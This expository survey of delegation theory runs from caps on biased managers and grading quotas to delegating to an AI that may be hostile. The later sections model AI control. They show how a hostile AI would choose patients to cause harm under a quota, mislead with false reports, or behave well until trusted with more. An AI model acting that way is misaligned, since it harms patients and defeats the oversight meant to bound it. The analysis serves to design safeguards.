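Suppose the right investment θ is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 million. The manager always wants to spend b more than θ, and the company knows b. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the actual investment and θ. The manager's loss is the square of the difference between the actual investment and θ + b, so the manager spends the permitted amount closest to θ + b.

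A cap of c matters only when θ is above c − b, and the manager then spends exactly c. If the company knew only that θ was between c − b and 1, it would want to spend the average of that range, (1 + c − b)/2. The best cap equals this amount, so c = 1 − b.

With b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. The manager overspends by 0.2 when θ is below 0.6, and spends 0.8 otherwise. The expected loss is b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3, or about 0.029.

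| Rule when b = 0.2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Full freedom | 0.040 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Fixed investment of 0.5 | 0.083 |

The best cap falls as the bias b grows. Once b reaches 1/2, the company does best to fix the investment at 0.5 and ignore what the manager knows.

The company could also forbid some amounts below the cap. Suppose it forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6. A manager who wants to spend 0.45 will spend 0.4, and one who wants to spend 0.55 will spend 0.6. These changes cancel out on average, but they make the error more variable, so the expected loss rises from 0.0293 to 0.0300. In general, forbidding a range of width w adds w³/12 to the expected loss. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Holmstrom proved that an interval is the best permitted set when the state is uniform, losses are squared and the bias is constant. Later authors extended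 the result to many other cases.

However, holes in the permitted range can help when the state has a different distribution. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right amount is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent wants 0.1 more. If the principal permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent always chooses the right one. The best cap, 0.9, lets the agent choose 0.5 when 0.4 is right, which gives an expected loss of 0.005.

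Holes can also encourage an agent to learn about the state. A manager with a bias of 0.2 who hasn't studied the local market would spend 0.7, so forbidding amounts around 0.7 gives the manager a stronger reason to study it. Ball and Gao find that the principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. Without information, a biased agent and the principal favor different actions, so the principal loses less by forbidding the agent's favorite.

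### When the size of the bias is unknown

A mistake about the bias does little harm if the company uses a cap. Suppose it sets a cap of 0.8 because it believes b is 0.2, but b is 0.3. The expected loss is 0.057, compared with 0.054 under the best cap for that bias. If the company knows only that the bias is between 0 and 0.2, a cap of 0.8 also minimizes the worst-case expected loss. The loss under this cap is highest when the bias is 0.2, and no other permitted set gives a lower loss at that bias.

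Now suppose the bias is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability. The best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.71. The company would like to set a cap of 0.9 if the manager's bias is 0.1 and a cap of 0.6 if it is 0.4, but if it offered a choice between these caps, the manager would take 0.9 in either case.

*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner 2018) shows how a principal can get agents with different biases to choose different sets of permitted actions. The agent knows its bias when it chooses a set, but learns the state of the world only afterwards. One set allows low and high actions but excludes a range between them, and the other allows only moderate actions. The less biased agent chooses the first set because it expects to need the low actions. The more biased agent rarely or never wants those, so it chooses the moderate set.

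Whether such a choice helps depends on how much the principal dislikes large errors. With squared losses, Tanner proves that a single cap is best for any number of possible biases and any probabilities, as long as the state is uniform and independent of the bias. If the loss equals the size of the error, a small gap in the permitted actions does not raise the principal's expected loss, so offering a choice can help.

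For example, with biases of 0.1 and 0.4 and this simpler loss, the best single cap is 0.75. The company could instead let the manager choose between two sets. The first allows amounts up to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.76, and the second allows amounts from 0.4 to 0.75. A manager with a bias of 0.1 chooses the first set, and one with a bias of 0.4 chooses the second. The company gains because the less biased manager has a slightly higher cap, but the company's expected loss falls by only 0.4 percent, which hardly seems worth the complication.

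### An agent that may respond to a limit in unexpected ways

So far, the manager has always chosen the permitted amount closest to its favorite. But a principal may know what an agent would do if unrestricted, perhaps from watching it, without knowing what compromise it would make under a restriction. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) study this case in *Robust Delegation*. Their principal has a prior over states and knows the agent's favorite action in each state. The agent may rank the other actions in any way, as long as moving away from its favorite in a straight line always makes it worse off. The principal applies the worst-case criterion to these unknown rankings.

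The analysis depends on which permitted actions are "visible" from the agent's favorite, meaning that no other permitted action lies on the straight line between the two. The agent never takes an action that isn't visible, because it would prefer the permitted action in between. But it might take any visible action, since some possible ranking puts that action first or nearly first.

The manager in the earlier example may not spend between 0.4 and 0.6. If the manager's favorite amount is 0.45, the choice could be either 0.4 or 0.6. A manager who dislikes underspending more than overspending might choose 0.6, although 0.4 is closer. The principal must allow for this whenever the favorite is in this hole, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.040, the same as with full freedom, compared with 0.029 without the hole.

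In Jia's example, the permitted set containing only 0.4 and 0.9 gave a perfect result. But when the right amount is 0.4, the agent's favorite is 0.5 and both permitted amounts are visible. If the agent then chooses 0.9, the expected loss is 0.125. The expected loss under a cap of 0.9 is still 0.005.

Alonso and colleagues prove that filling in the holes never lowers the guarantee:

1. Take any permitted set and fill in its holes, so that every point between two permitted actions is also permitted.
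2. Any action that is now visible either was visible before or lies between actions that were.
3. The principal's payoff has a single peak, so an action that lies between others is at least as good for the principal as the worst of them.
4. The worst action the agent might take is therefore no worse than before.

When the action is a single number, a set without holes is an interval. An agent facing an interval takes its favorite action if that is permitted and otherwise takes the nearest end, regardless of how it ranks the other actions. A principal who doesn't know that ranking would therefore choose the same interval as one who knows the agent's preferences completely. In the running example, the best interval is still the cap of 0.8.

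In a 2025 presentation of the same work, Alonso and colleagues add that if an interval is best for some set of possible preferences, it remains best for any larger set they consider, so knowing less about the agent's preferences never weakens the case for intervals. Filling in the holes also never lowers the guarantee when the principal knows only a range that contains the agent's favorite.

### Decisions with several parts

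A limit can cause more trouble when a decision has more than one part. Suppose an official changes two budgets in response to news. The official's favorite response, θ, is a point in a disk of radius 1, where each axis measures the change in one budget. The minister agrees with the official about the mix but wants a smaller response, λθ, where λ is between 0 and 1. All directions of θ are equally likely, and the minister's loss is the squared distance between the actual response and λθ.

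The minister could limit the size of the response to some radius r. If the official always chooses the nearest permitted point, the limit reduces the size of the response without changing the mix. The best radius can then be found in the same way as the best cap. If the size of the official's favorite response is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the minister's ideal size averages λ(1 + r)/2 in the cases where the limit binds. The best radius equals this average, so r = λ/(2 − λ), which is 1/3 when λ is 1/2. If the official's favorite is instead equally likely to be any point of the disk, large favorites are more common, and the best radius when λ is 1/2 is about 0.37.

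The limit works less well if the minister doesn't know how the official makes compromises. Suppose λ is 0.6, so the best radius is about 0.43, and the official wants to add 1 to the first budget and nothing to the second. Under the limit, the official might add 0.18 to the first and 0.39 to the second. An official who cares mainly about hiring would do this if money in the second budget paid for about twice as many staff as the same amount in the first.

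Let s be the size of the official's favorite response. If s is greater than r, the worst visible point is where a straight line from θ just touches the edge of the permitted disk. The minister's loss there is

λ²s² + (1 − 2λ)r².

If s is at most r, the official chooses θ and the loss is (1 − λ)²s², which equals λ²s² + (1 − 2λ)s². If the official may not respond at all, the loss is λ²s². Freedom therefore changes the worst-case loss by (1 − 2λ) times the square of s or r, whichever is smaller. When λ is below 1/2, freedom increases the loss, so the best radius is zero. When λ is above 1/2, freedom reduces the loss, so the minister should set no limit. At exactly 1/2, every radius gives the same guarantee. Alonso and colleagues prove that no permitted set of any other shape gives a better guarantee.

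The following table gives the expected loss when λ is 0.6 and every size of response is equally likely.

| Limit on the size of the response | If the official keeps the mix | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No response allowed | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.094 |
| No limit | 0.053 | 0.053 |

Full freedom is best under the worst-case criterion, even though the minister never wants a response larger than 0.6. But the limit of 0.43 gives a much lower loss if the official keeps the mix. A minister who thinks the official will either keep the mix or do the worst possible thing should remove the limit only if the probability of the worst is above about 52 percent, and for many officials it is probably lower.

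Requiring the two budget changes to add up to a fixed total is riskier. The permitted points then form a line, and all of them are visible from any favorite that isn't on it. The official might choose any of them, so the guarantee is worse than that of the best fixed response.

Alonso and colleagues also consider an agent that agrees with the principal on most parts of a decision, with n₂ parts on which they agree and n₁ on which they may disagree. Each part is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's preferred number is the state itself. With squared losses and a uniform state, giving the agent full freedom gives the principal the best guarantee if n₂ is more than 12 times n₁. More generally, the required ratio of n₂ to n₁ is (1 + q)2^q/γ, where q is the power in the loss function and γ is a lower bound on the density of the state.

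Giving the agent full freedom can be best here because limiting one choice may distort the others. Suppose a company caps its manager's travel spending. If the manager wants to exceed the cap, every combination of the other choices becomes visible, and in the worst case the company loses an average of 0.58 on each of them. The cap can save at most 1 on travel, so it isn't worth having if there are two or more other choices. The ratio of 12 is higher because it is enough to rule out every other kind of limit too. Few managers would ruin all their other decisions because of a travel cap, so the result seems more useful as a warning about side effects than as a reason to remove every cap.

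Payments for particular actions don't improve the guarantee. In the worst case, the agent cares only about money and takes whichever action pays most, regardless of the state. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011) makes the same point about teachers. A principled teacher would ignore a bonus for giving certain grades, while an apathetic one would maximize the bonus before thinking about the students. Carroll's contracts avoid this problem because they pay for output that the principal values, and because the agent is known to care about pay.

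### Many similar decisions

A principal with many decisions to delegate can restrict them as a group. Frankel's main example is a school that knows little about how a teacher likes to grade. The teacher may be generous or harsh, or may give too many very high and very low grades. The school can require a fixed number of each grade and let the teacher decide which students get them.

Suppose there are two students, and the quality of each one's work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. The school wants each grade to equal the quality of the work, and its loss is the squared error. If it gives both students 0.5, the expected loss per student is 1/12, or 0.083. It can instead ask the teacher to rank the students and give 2/3 to the better one and 1/3 to the other, which are the average qualities for those ranks. The expected loss per student falls to 1/18,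 or 0.056.

The ranking works with any teacher who likes giving a higher grade more, or dislikes it less, when the work is better. Such a teacher can't gain by swapping the grades of better and worse work, so generous and harsh teachers both rank honestly. Frankel calls this aligned delegation, because every possible agent acts as if it shared the principal's preferences.

If the school knows that the teacher's only bias is to shift every grade up or down by the same amount, it can allow more freedom by fixing only the average grade. Let θᵢ be the quality of student i's work and aᵢ the grade, and suppose the teacher would like to give θᵢ + λ. Ignoring terms that the teacher can't affect, the teacher maximizes

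−Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ)² + 2λΣaᵢ.

The first sum is the school's own objective. If the rule fixes the total of the grades, the second sum is constant and λ no longer affects the grades. For example, suppose the two students deserve 0.8 and 0.6 and the grades must average 0.5. A generous teacher and a harsh one will both give them 0.6 and 0.4.

Economists call this rule a budget. The next table shows how it compares with a ranking for three teachers.

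| Rule | Teacher shifts all grades equally | Teacher wants equal grades | Teacher wants extreme grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grade for both | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ranking with grades 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Average grade of 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The budget is better only if the school is right about the kind of bias the teacher has. Frankel shows that if the teacher might also spread the grades out or bunch them together, the school can set both their average and their variance.

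Frankel proves that these rules have the best guarantees for the preferences they allow. When the range of preferences the teacher may have is wide enough, any rule that leaves the list of grades open would let some possible teacher, who cares enough about, say, giving high grades, give the same list whatever the quality of the work. The school would do at least as well by fixing that list in advance.

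The rules work better when the agent makes more decisions. With n students, a ranking achieves (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the possible improvement over giving everyone the same grade, and a budget achieves (n − 1)/n. For a class of 30, these fractions are about 94 and 97 percent.

The teacher can't rank the students if the first must be graded before the second one's work is seen. The school can instead set a quota by supplying two grades and letting the teacher use each once. The first student gets the low grade if their quality is below 1/2, in which case their quality averages 1/4. Otherwise the low grade goes to the second student, whose quality averages 1/2. The best low grade is therefore 3/8, and the best high grade is 5/8. This quota achieves 19 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 33 percent for the ranking. It also requires stronger assumptions about preferences, because the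 teacher has to compare the first student with one whose work is still unknown.

All these rules depend on the teacher treating the students alike. A teacher who always puts a favorite first raises the expected loss under the ranking to 0.111, which is worse than giving both students the same grade. A hostile teacher who reverses the ranking raises it to 0.167. Fudenberg and Liang study quotas for an AI that might be hostile in this way.

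The school also needs to know how quality is distributed. If the two students always do equally good work, the ranking again has an expected loss of 0.111, because it forces the teacher to give them different grades. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a principal who knows the agent's preferences but not how the states are distributed or related to each other. If the decisions are similar enough, such a principal gains nothing by linking them and can set a separate rule for each.

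### Drawing the limit at random

The best cap for the shop manager also depended on a prior under which every right amount was equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the agent's bias, b, but has no prior over states and judges a rule by its loss in the worst state. If the principal must use a fixed permitted set, full freedom is best when b is at most 1/2, and a fixed action of 1/2 is best when b is larger. The worst-state loss is then the smaller of b² and 1/4. When b is at most 1/2, a cap of 1 − b has the same worst-state loss as full freedom, so the company can keep its cap of 0.8 without raising that loss.

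The principal can improve the guarantee by choosing the permitted set at random and telling the agent which set was drawn. When b is 1/2, every fixed set has a worst-state loss of at least 0.25. The principal can do better by permitting only the action 1/4 with probability 1/3, and any action from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The loss from the single action is largest in high states, where it reaches 9/16, while the loss from the interval is largest in low states, where it reaches 1/4. Because no state is the worst for both sets, the loss averaged over the draw is at most 3/16, or about 0.19, in any state.

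He and colleagues find that the best random rule always allows a low default action a₀, never allows the actions just above it, and sometimes allows an interval of higher actions whose ends are random. The default is a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)), and the worst-state loss is a₀². With b = 1/2, the rule reduces the loss from 0.25 to 0.17. But with b = 0.2, the loss falls only from 0.040 to 0.039, so a principal with a mildly biased agent gains almost nothing from the extra complexity. The rule is still best if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias.

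In Jia's model, the principal knows only the average state and nothing else about its distribution. The best rule is to draw a cap at random, announce it, and let the agent choose anything below it. Suppose the agent's favorite action lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.6, and the principal always wants 0.2 less. No fixed cap guarantees an expected loss below 0.04. If the cap is at least 0.6, the agent's favorite could always be 0.6, and the agent would take an action that is 0.2 too high. If the cap is lower, the favorite could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the cap would be too tight whenever the favorite is 1.

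If the cap is instead 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 0.8 otherwise, the guaranteed loss falls to 0.0375, for the same reason that a random share of output has a better guarantee than a fixed one. Jia proves that the best random cap has a better guarantee than any fixed cap, and that more complicated rules don't improve on it, provided that the agent's average favorite is greater than its bias. With a known prior, random caps would be pointless, since their expected loss is the average of the losses from the separate caps. Jia concedes that random legal caps are uncommon.

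Random rules with holes have a further weakness if the principal doesn't know how the agent chooses when its favorite action isn't permitted. In He and colleagues' rule with b = 1/2, the default is about 0.41 and the higher interval may start as low as 0.59. When it starts there, the agent's favorite in the lowest state, 0.5, is halfway between the two, so an agent with even a slight preference for larger actions would choose 0.59 over the default. A random cap avoids this problem because each permitted set is an interval, so an agent whose favorite is above the cap will choose the cap.

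## Delegation when the agent may be aligned or hostile

The managers and teachers in the previous section were biased, but none of them tried to make the principal fail. A rule that copes with bias may backfire when the agent is hostile, as Frankel's ranking did when a teacher reversed the ranking. Fudenberg and Liang ask how much a principal should delegate to an AI that may be either aligned or hostile.

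Suppose a hospital must decide who gets a risky treatment. Treating a patient who will benefit is worth 1, treating one who won't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows from past records what share of each group of patients will benefit, but not which patients. An AI may be able to tell from scans or genetic data. The hospital can't follow the AI's reasoning, but it can count treatments. It therefore sets the share of each group that the AI must treat (a quota) and lets the AI choose the patients. It can also limit the data that the AI sees.

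### Why a quota alone gives an even trade

Suppose first that the data may show exactly who will benefit. In a group where half the patients would benefit, the hospital's average payoff per patient is 0 whether it treats everyone or no one. If it tells the AI to treat half the group, an aligned AI picks the patients who will benefit, and the average payoff is 0.5. A hostile AI picks the other half, and the average payoff is −0.5.

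In a group where 80 percent would benefit, treating everyone yields a payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a quota of 80 percent, an aligned AI leaves out the patients who wouldn't benefit, and the payoff rises to 0.8. A hostile AI leaves out patients who would benefit, so it treats 60 percent of the group successfully and 20 percent unsuccessfully, and the payoff falls to 0.4.

In both groups, relying on the AI raises the best payoff by exactly as much as it lowers the worst one. In the 80 percent group, the AI only chooses who goes untreated. Leaving out a patient who wouldn't benefit gains 1, and leaving out one who would loses 1. A quota of 90 percent halves the number it can leave out, which gives 0.7 at best and 0.5 at worst. On a graph of best against worst payoffs, changing the quota moves the hospital along a line with a slope of −1. If the hospital takes a weighted average of the best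 and worst payoffs, as Hurwicz proposed, it should rely on the AI only when the weight on the worst is below 1/2, in either group.

The quota is still worth having. The 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang's paper had no quota. The AI reported how the data related to success, and the designer treated everyone whose reported chance of success was at least 1/2. Suppose 40 percent of patients would benefit, and only those patients carry some marker. A hostile AI can report that nobody with the marker would benefit, but that two thirds of the others would. This fits the hospital's records, because two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent. The hospital then treats the 60 percent without the marker, none of whom would benefit, and gets −0.6. With a quota of 40 percent, the worst case is −0.4. The best case is 0.4 with or without the quota.

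### Limiting what the data can show

The hospital can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss by restricting the data. In the 50 percent group, suppose the data may show that a patient is certain to benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance is below 1/4. Since the average chance is 1/2, at most a third of the group can be certain to benefit, and everyone else then has a chance of 1/4. The hospital sets a quota of one third. An aligned AI treats the patients who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 0.33. A hostile AI treats patients whose chance is 1/4, each of whom lowers the payoff by 0.5 on average, so the payoff is −0.17. The possible gain is now twice the possible loss.

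| Share of group who would benefit | Chances the data can show | Quota | Payoff if AI is aligned | Payoff if AI is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | AI not used | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 to 1 | 33% | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 80 percent | AI not used | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80 percent | 0 to 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 80 percent | 0 to 0.9 | 89% | 0.71 | 0.51 |
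| 80 percent | 0.1 to 1 | 78% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

In the 80 percent group, the hospital should limit the data at the other end. Without the AI, it would treat everyone in this group, so the AI's job is to find the few patients who should go without treatment. An aligned AI needs data that single out hopeless cases, while data that single out certain successes mainly help a hostile AI choose whom to deprive. If the data never show a chance above 0.9, an aligned AI gains the hospital 1 for each hopeless case it leaves out, and a hostile AI loses it only 0.8 for each patient it deprives. Under the opposite limit, where no chance is below 0.1, the gain is 0.8 and the loss is 1, which is worse than having no limit.

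Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best limits are always one-sided in this way. When fewer than half of a group would benefit, the hospital should never restrict evidence that the treatment will work, but may restrict evidence that it will fail. When more than half would benefit, it should do the reverse.

Limits on data help most in groups where the treatment is close to a coin toss. The lowest chance that the data can show cannot be above the group's average. If only 10 percent of a group would benefit, each patient that a hostile AI treats may therefore cost at least 0.8 on average, against a gain of 1 for each success that an aligned AI finds. If 4/9 would benefit, the hospital can bring that cost down to almost 1/9. Fudenberg and Liang's example has three age groups, and their formula gives the weight on the worst case at which the hospital should stop using the AI:

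| Age group | Share who would benefit | Stop using the AI at a weight of |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

A cautious hospital gains little even where it uses the AI. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the best policy for the youngest group is to let the data show chances from 1/3 to 1 and to treat one sixth of the patients. The payoff is 0.17 at best and −0.06 at worst, whereas an aligned AI with unrestricted data could achieve 0.44.

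### If the hospital is wrong about the data or the quota

An error in the base rate makes the trade worse. If the hospital thinks 50 percent of a group would benefit but the true share is 40 percent, a 50 percent quota yields 0.3 at best and −0.5 at worst, so the hospital risks more than it can gain.

An error about what can be learned from the data may be more common. Suppose the hospital believes that no patient's chance can look lower than 1/4, but the AI finds a pattern that identifies hopeless cases. The loss from a quota of one third can then be 0.33 instead of 0.17. Knowing such limits seems the hardest of the model's conditions to meet, since a hospital wants an AI partly because it may find patterns that nobody knew about. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose the limits freely and leave for future work which limits a real dataset could satisfy.

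Counting treatments is easier than judging each one, but a quota limits the total harm only if the harm from each case is limited. In the model, the loss from any one patient is at most 1. If the AI instead approves changes to a bank's software, a 10 percent quota gives little protection, because one bad change could empty the accounts.

The worst case doesn't depend on the AI having a fixed objective, because no AI can do more damage than one trying to do as much as possible. But the model leaves out an AI that shares most of the hospital's aims, and one that behaves well until the hospital trusts it with a larger quota. If either is possible, the weight on the worst case is a poor proxy for the probability of misalignment.

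### Trusting an agent with one problem or with any

Many misaligned agents are useful and not hostile, such as a financial adviser who charges high fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) weigh an agent's misalignment against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the problems it can take on.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If he shared Alice's aims, he would leave the box shut only after ruling out 8, and Alice would get 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. An eager Bob always opens the box, which gives Alice 2. A reluctant Bob opens it only after ruling out −5, which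 gives her 1.83. The average is 1.92, so Alice should narrowly prefer to decide for herself.

A smaller misalignment would do no harm here. If Bob overvalued an open box by less than 1, or undervalued it by less than 1.5, he would make the same choices as an aligned agent. But if he also decided about other boxes, even a small misalignment could matter. For example, if he overvalued open boxes by 0.9, he would open one that was certain to contain −0.5.

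Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that Alice would prefer one option to another if she knew Bob's beliefs and aims, but that Bob would choose the other. If the options' results differ only when Bob has those beliefs and aims, Alice does worse by delegating than by choosing her preferred option herself. She can therefore be willing to delegate every problem only if there is no such disagreement. Even an agent with exactly her aims must satisfy a strict condition, which Dorst and colleagues identified in 2021. Whenever Alice learns that Bob expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too.

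The standard is this high because it covers every problem anyone could construct, including those designed around a disagreement. For a narrower range of problems, Alice can delegate even if she thinks Bob's beliefs are wrong. Suppose Bob puts the chance of rain at 60 percent before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one, and Alice cannot tell the days apart. She should let him decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, whatever its price. At a price of 0.5, he buys only on wet days. At 0.9, he wrongly refuses even on wet days, but Alice would also have refused.

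An agent's reach, or the range of options it can find, can matter more than its accuracy or alignment. In another example, Alice meets one of three boxes at random. One is worth 2 on average if opened, and the others are worth nothing to her, so her expected payoff is 0.67. Bob reasons as she does, but he can also find two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5. His expected payoff is 1.9, so Alice would gain by delegating even if he kept 1 for himself. Reach can also make delegation more dangerous, because an AI may have harmful options that a person lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation.

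These calculations require an agent with stable beliefs and aims, whereas Fudenberg and Liang's worst case does not. Herrmann and colleagues concede that AI systems may not have stable beliefs and aims, and that the preferences of these systems may change with context. They argue that this makes broad delegation harder to justify. It also weakens the case for narrow delegation, because an agent's good choices on one set of problems would then be poor evidence of how it will choose on the next.

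### Advice that may be false

A principal can also keep the decision and use the AI only as an adviser. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) suppose that the adviser reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise report anything. They look for the decision rule that gives the principal the best worst-case payoff.

For example, suppose a town must choose how much to prepare for a flood, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level is 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it doesn't, and the town's loss is the square of its error. The town minimizes its expected loss by choosing a level equal to the probability of a flood, which it puts at 1/2. An adviser has a better estimate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and reports it truthfully with probability 5/6.

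| How the town uses the report | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.250 |
| Takes every report at face value | 0.264 |
| Takes reports from 30 to 70 percent at face value, and treats others as the nearer limit | 0.219 |

Taking every report at face value is worse than ignoring the adviser, because a hostile adviser will report 100 percent when a flood is unlikely and 0 when it is likely. The best rule limits how much a false report can influence the town. Truthful reports above 70 percent have a probability of 1/4, and the estimates behind them average 85 percent. False reports in that range have a probability of 1/12, and the estimates behind them average 25 percent. Together, the estimates average 70 percent, so the town should treat any report above 70 percent as 70 percent if a hostile adviser hides its false reports among the true ones. Unlike the buyer who offered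 a menu to a supplier, the town doesn't need to commit to its rule in advance.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule works this way: the principal accepts beliefs within a range and treats any belief outside it as the nearest safe one. The range widens as the probability that the adviser is truthful rises. In the example, it runs from 8 to 92 percent when that probability is 0.99 and shrinks to nothing when it is 1/2.

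When there are more than two possibilities, an adviser can be useful even if it is probably hostile. Suppose a machine has one of ten equally likely faults, and an adviser who knows which one names it only 20 percent of the time. A mechanic who checks the named fault first will be right twice as often as by guessing. A hostile adviser can name the wrong fault, but it can't make all ten look equally likely. If the principal can only accept or reject something and has no information of its own, the adviser must again tell the truth more than half the time for its advice to help.

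It's hard to see how anyone would know the probability that an AI is truthful. The town's estimate of that probability can be somewhat wrong, because the flood rule does better than ignoring the adviser as long as the true probability is above about 68 percent. The town must also know how accurate a truthful adviser's estimates are, whereas Fudenberg and Liang's hospital doesn't need to know how the data relate to success. An AI's stated confidence may not help, because in the model in *The Confidence Game* (2026) the user sees one report that may come from either an honest or a strategic agent.

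### Competition among misaligned advisers

A principal who can consult several advisers may not need any of them to be aligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each model values the patient's health but also gets a bonus b when the doctor prescribes its company's drug. If the doctor must prescribe one of the two drugs, the biases cancel out when the models' objectives are averaged, leaving the doctor's own objective plus a constant, b/2.

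More generally, Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the advisers' objectives stays within ε of the user's objective, apart from a constant. The user then loses at most 2ε compared with having one perfectly aligned adviser. The proof considers any equilibrium among the advisers:

1. No adviser would gain by switching to the advice that a perfectly aligned adviser would give.
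2. If one did switch, the user would do at least as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, because she could ignore the others. She would also make the same decisions whichever adviser had switched.
3. No adviser gains from the switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise.
4. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff, apart from the constant, both before and after the switch. The user's payoff therefore can't rise by more than 2ε.

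The second step holds if a perfectly aligned adviser could show the user her best action. The theorem also requires all the advisers to have the same information, and the user to know how each of them responds to questions. It allows for a hostile adviser, who can have a weight of zero, but not for advisers who coordinate their advice.

Averaging does not remove a bias that all the advisers share. If the doctor may also prescribe nothing, the average of the two models favors either drug over nothing by b/2, and the theorem allows a loss of up to b/2. With ten companies, both figures fall to b/10, because each model is biased only toward its own company's drug. But if every model were biased toward drugs in general, adding more models would not reduce that bias.

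To test whether a good average exists, Collina and colleagues wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical views and 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfectly aligned models. They had a language model judge 1,000 scenarios under each prompt. The best weighted average of the rewordings' judgments was much closer to the original prompt's judgments than those of any single rewording. They found the same with film ratings, and with opinion polls in which real people's answers replaced the original prompt. An average with freely chosen weights cannot fit worse than the best single model, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Rewording a prompt also tends to produce scattered errors, which cancel out more easily than errors that competing companies' models have in common.

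A customer who tries several AI systems and then uses only the best one needs fewer assumptions. Collina and colleagues prove that when systems compete to be chosen again, the customer does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned system, without any condition on how information is distributed. The customer must be able to measure how well each system serves them, and the supplier must keep providing the system the customer tested.

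## Learning an agent's response by giving instructions repeatedly

A customer who tries a few AI systems can simply keep the best one. A principal who tries out contracts has infinitely many to choose from, and a small change in one payment can make the agent act quite differently. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, study how fast such a principal can learn. Each round of their model has four steps:

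1. A new agent arrives. Its type comes from a fixed distribution that the principal doesn't know.
2. The principal posts a contract.
3. The agent takes the action that earns it the most in that round.
4. The principal sees the result, but not the action or the type. It pays the agent and may change the next contract.

A company that posts thousands of similar tasks on an online labor market is in roughly this position. Its regret over S rounds is how much less it gains in total than it would have with the best single contract. Results and payments lie between 0 and 1, and a regret of 10,000 over a million rounds is an average loss of 0.01 per round. The figures below ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how quickly regret grows but not how much a particular company would lose.

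### Why a share of output is easy to learn

Paying slightly too large a share costs the principal little, but paying slightly too small a share can cost much more. A larger share never makes the agent switch to an action with a lower average output, so a principal who exceeds the best share by ε loses at most a fraction ε of the output. In the example with three actions, the principal earns 3 with a share of 0.50, 2.94 with a share of 0.51, and only 2.04 with a share of 0.49.

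The principal can therefore try only the shares on a grid with steps of ε. One of them is at most ε above the best share, so using the grid adds at most εS to the total regret. Finding the best of the roughly 1/ε shares on the grid adds about √(S/ε), because it takes many trials to tell a good share from a lucky one. The two amounts are equal when ε = S^(−1/3), which gives a regret of order S^(2/3). For a million rounds, the principal would try about 100 shares and have a regret of about 10,000. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method achieves a lower order, even if all the agents are identical.

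Most of this regret comes from the randomness of results. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) cites an earlier result for a principal who immediately sees the average profit from each share, instead of one random result. That principal's regret grows only with log log S, which is less than 3 for a million rounds.

### Why other contracts take longer to learn

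A principal who can set every payment separately doesn't know which ones she can raise without a large loss. In the example with three actions, the contract (0, 0, 3) earns her 3.5. Raising the last payment by 0.1 reduces this to 3.42, but raising the middle payment by 0.1 makes the agent switch to action 2 and reduces it to 2.45.

Adding a small fraction of the principal's profit to each payment, the repair described earlier, is always fairly safe. Zhu and colleagues show that any contract in a narrow cone around the direction of this change earns almost as much as the original. Their method tries contracts in enough of these cones to cover every possibility, but the number of cones grows exponentially with the number of possible results. With m possible results and S rounds, the method's regret is of order S^(1 − 1/(2m + 1)), or about 518,000 for ten results and a million rounds. They also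 stated that no method could do better than order S^(1 − 1/(m + 2)), or about 316,000 in the same case.

That lower limit was slightly too high. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) gives a method with regret of order S^(m/(m + 1)), or about 285,000, and proves that no method has a lower order. The two limits differ because the earlier proof left one result out of its count. That proof also had a flaw that matters when there are more than two results, so the 2026 paper gives a new one.

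| Possible results | Order of regret | Regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | S^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | S^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| 5 | S^(5/6) | 100,000 |
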